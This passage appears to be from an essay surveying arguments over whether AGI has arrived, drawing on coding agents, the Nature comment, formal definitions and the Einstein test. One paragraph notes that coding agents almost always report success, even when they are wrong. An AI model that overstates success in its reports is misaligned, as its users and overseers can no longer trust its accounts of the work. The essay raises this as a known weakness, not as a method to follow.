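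Krakauer also compared models of about the same age on four of the benchmarks. The single factor explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. Models may have become more specialised, but the later group contained only four models, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

### The claim in *Nature*

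The best-known argument that AGI has arrived is a February 2026 comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, describes a standard for general intelligence that requires breadth across many fields and depth within them. It does not require a mind that works like a human one, nor does it require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either.

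Chen and colleagues divide the evidence for general intelligence into three levels. The lowest is holding an adequate conversation. The second is winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is making revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever do. They say the best models already meet the first two levels, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

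One reply to the objection that AI has no goals of its own is to accept that coding agents usually act only when a user gives them a task, but deny that intelligence requires such goals. On this view, a model is like the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent even if it only ever answered questions.

Other writers base their arguments more directly on coding. *AGI is Here* is an essay by a programmer who had spent about two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 in February 2026. It defines an AGI as a system that can think, plan, achieve goals and adapt well enough to attempt most human tasks. The programmer called the models "minimum viable AGI", partly because they could take on more coding work than a junior engineer. A reader replied that the models are much less competent outside coding. The programmer later said the essay was an expression of alarm, not a rigorous argument.

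Miessler defines general intelligence as the ability to replace human workers. In July 2025, he thought Claude Code needed only more tools, scaffolding and long-term memory to replace an average office worker. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, uses a qualified term for systems that match experts at many cognitive tasks but perform unevenly, and judges them by what they do.

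Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* defines AGI as software that can pursue goals in different fields, learn new skills and work with people. It points out that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave no definition when he claimed that AGI had arrived.

### Replies to the *Nature* comment

Daniel Story, in a reply on Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, then call requiring a body "an anthropocentric bias". Some human cognitive tasks involve movement, so an intelligent alien without a body might not meet their definition. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". They could fix this by limiting the definition to tasks that don't involve movement, but that would also narrow their conclusion.

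The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more basic objection, that behaviour alone doesn't prove intelligence. A large enough table, with a suitable reply to every possible message, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Nobody could build one, since there are about 10¹⁴⁷ possible messages of 100 characters using just 30 symbols, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but the objection doesn't depend on building it. When we judge other people's intelligence, we also know that their brains work much like ours.

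Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we already have a sufficient explanation for a language model's behaviour, because engineers built it to predict the next piece of text. He would accept a claim of AGI only if this mechanism could not fully account for what the model does. That test seems too strict, because any program's behaviour follows from its mechanism, and it is hard to see how one could pass. Knowing that Claude predicts text also doesn't explain how it found a valid proof, just as knowing that neurons fire doesn't explain how Alpöge chose his approach.

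*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects to the comment's reliance on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argues that claims of AGI confuse benchmark results with flexibility in the real world. Projects like Bun's port partly answer Marcus's objection because people depend on the resulting code, but they show flexibility only within software.

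Agents also make mistakes that no competent person would. For example, Opus 4.8 reported to Luu that one task was using 514% of the available resources. Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and biases, and often state them confidently. Strange mistakes alone therefore don't rule out general intelligence. But another reader of Daily Nous points out that a human expert can usually say roughly where their knowledge runs out. The weaknesses of an agent that almost always reports success are much harder to work around.

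### What formal definitions count

Formal definitions of AGI measure different things, so they disagree about how much coding matters. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) explains that *Levels of AGI* placed the leading models of the time at the lowest level, "Emerging AGI". Most people's idea of AGI corresponds to a higher level, "Competent AGI". An excellent compiler is evidence of performance in one field but little evidence of breadth.

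*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten equally weighted abilities, based on a leading theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Coding is not one of the ten, so it can count only indirectly, through abilities such as planning and reasoning. Even if coding were an eleventh ability and GPT-5 got full marks for it, the model's score would rise only to 61% (67 points out of 110).

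GPT-5 got no points for storing new long-term memories. Developers work around this weakness with notes and large context windows. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say that relying on long contexts fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated knowledge.

Carlini's compiler is some evidence against this, since the agents made progress for two weeks even though each session started with no memory of the last. This worked because the code, the tests and the agents' notes contained most of what they needed to know. Notes are less likely to be enough on a project like SkyWalking, where much of what an engineer needs to know is not in the code.

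Burnell and colleagues also divide intelligence into ten parts, but they compare a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Coding is a small part of several of the ten. Understanding code falls under perception, writing it under generation, and knowing about programming under memory. They recommend a profile across the ten parts instead of a single score. A system that scores below the typical person in even one part has a significant weakness, and superhuman coding can't compensate for it.

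Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under this definition, finishing a compiler is weak evidence of intelligence unless we know how much relevant training the model had. A project in a programming language invented after the model's training would be much better evidence. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark uses unfamiliar puzzles that people find easy, and the best entry in its 2025 competition solved 24% of the private set.

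Economic definitions of general intelligence are based on how much human work a system can replace, so the 30% rise in software releases that Demirer and colleagues found matters more than the quality of any single program.

Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several kinds of definition. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. The economic ones gave no clear answer without evidence about jobs, and the others did not support it. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The evidence was from 2024 and 2025, so newer models might get different results.

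### "Minimal AGI" and the Einstein test

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, a minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers everything the human mind can do, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies.

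In September 2026, Legg was still comfortable with his 50% forecast and thought it was too early to say that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On 25 November, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50% and provisionally estimated it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

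Most people can't program, so a minimal AGI doesn't have to be able to code. The software projects are relevant mainly because they show that agents can plan, use tools and keep working on a problem for a long time.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a much more demanding definition. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him saying at Davos in January that an AGI must have all human cognitive capabilities, including the ability to invent a new theory of physics or a new genre of art. He also requires physical skill. Hassabis said that solving Erdős's problems was far from enough, because coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one. Proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't be enough either, since Riemann supplied the conjecture.

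By October, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*). Legg's forecasts suggest a later date. He has said full AGI would follow minimal AGI by three to six years, so if minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would come between 2030 and 2033. He may have shortened that interval since. Hassabis also thinks important abilities are missing, and *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) lists continual learning, memory and more consistent reasoning.

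In February 2026, Hassabis proposed what he calls the Einstein test. Researchers would train a system only on knowledge available by 1911, then see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) quotes him as saying that if the system can, "it's AGI".

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at DeepMind, argued a month earlier in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models can't make this kind of discovery. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out what follows from a set of assumptions, and induction finds a general rule in many examples. Abduction proposes a new explanation, often from very little data. Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly have worked out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not have proposed them. The Riemann proof doesn't refute his view because it uses the standard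 assumptions of mathematics.

A few people have tried versions of the test. 张 describes a model trained only on texts from before 1900. When its creator described an experiment on light, the model suggested that light breaks into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of photons. But it usually failed, and it seemed to be imitating the language of old texts. Another model, supposedly limited to knowledge from before 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly. It is difficult to keep later knowledge out of the training data because some old documents have the wrong date.

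A failure on the test would be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from, so the model might have had too little training. Almost every human would fail too, which makes the test irrelevant to minimal AGI. A success would be impressive but not quite a repeat of Einstein's achievement, because by 1911 he had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. The model would therefore start with an important part of the theory.

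### Which disagreements are about words

If two people agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, their disagreement is mostly about words. Suppose a system writes software better than almost anyone and does other computer-based work as well as a typical adult. It has no body, and it forgets anything new that isn't in its notes. The definitions would classify it differently:

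| Definition | Would this system be AGI? |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Probably, because they don't require a body or perfection |
| *AGI is Here* | Yes, because it can attempt most human tasks |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Perhaps, if notes make up for its poor memory |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, because it can't store long-term memories |
| Hassabis | No, because it lacks physical skill and the highest human creativity |

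More evidence about the system's abilities would not settle these differences, but it would settle disagreements about how well coding ability carries over to work without a verifier, whether notes are enough for a project lasting years, and when a system will do everything a typical adult can do at a computer. Rerunning the tests by Ivanov and colleagues with current models would help with the first question. Having a model build something like syntaqlite without an expert would show more about how much the expert contributes.

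Maudlin's dispute with Chen and colleagues doesn't fit neatly into either group, because research into how models work could show whether they reason like people but not whether intelligence requires human-like reasoning.

Aguilera Briones points out that a declaration of AGI could affect regulation, contracts and the value of companies, and that some people who propose definitions would benefit from a particular answer. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject that kind of definition because the iPhone also makes billions and isn't generally intelligent.
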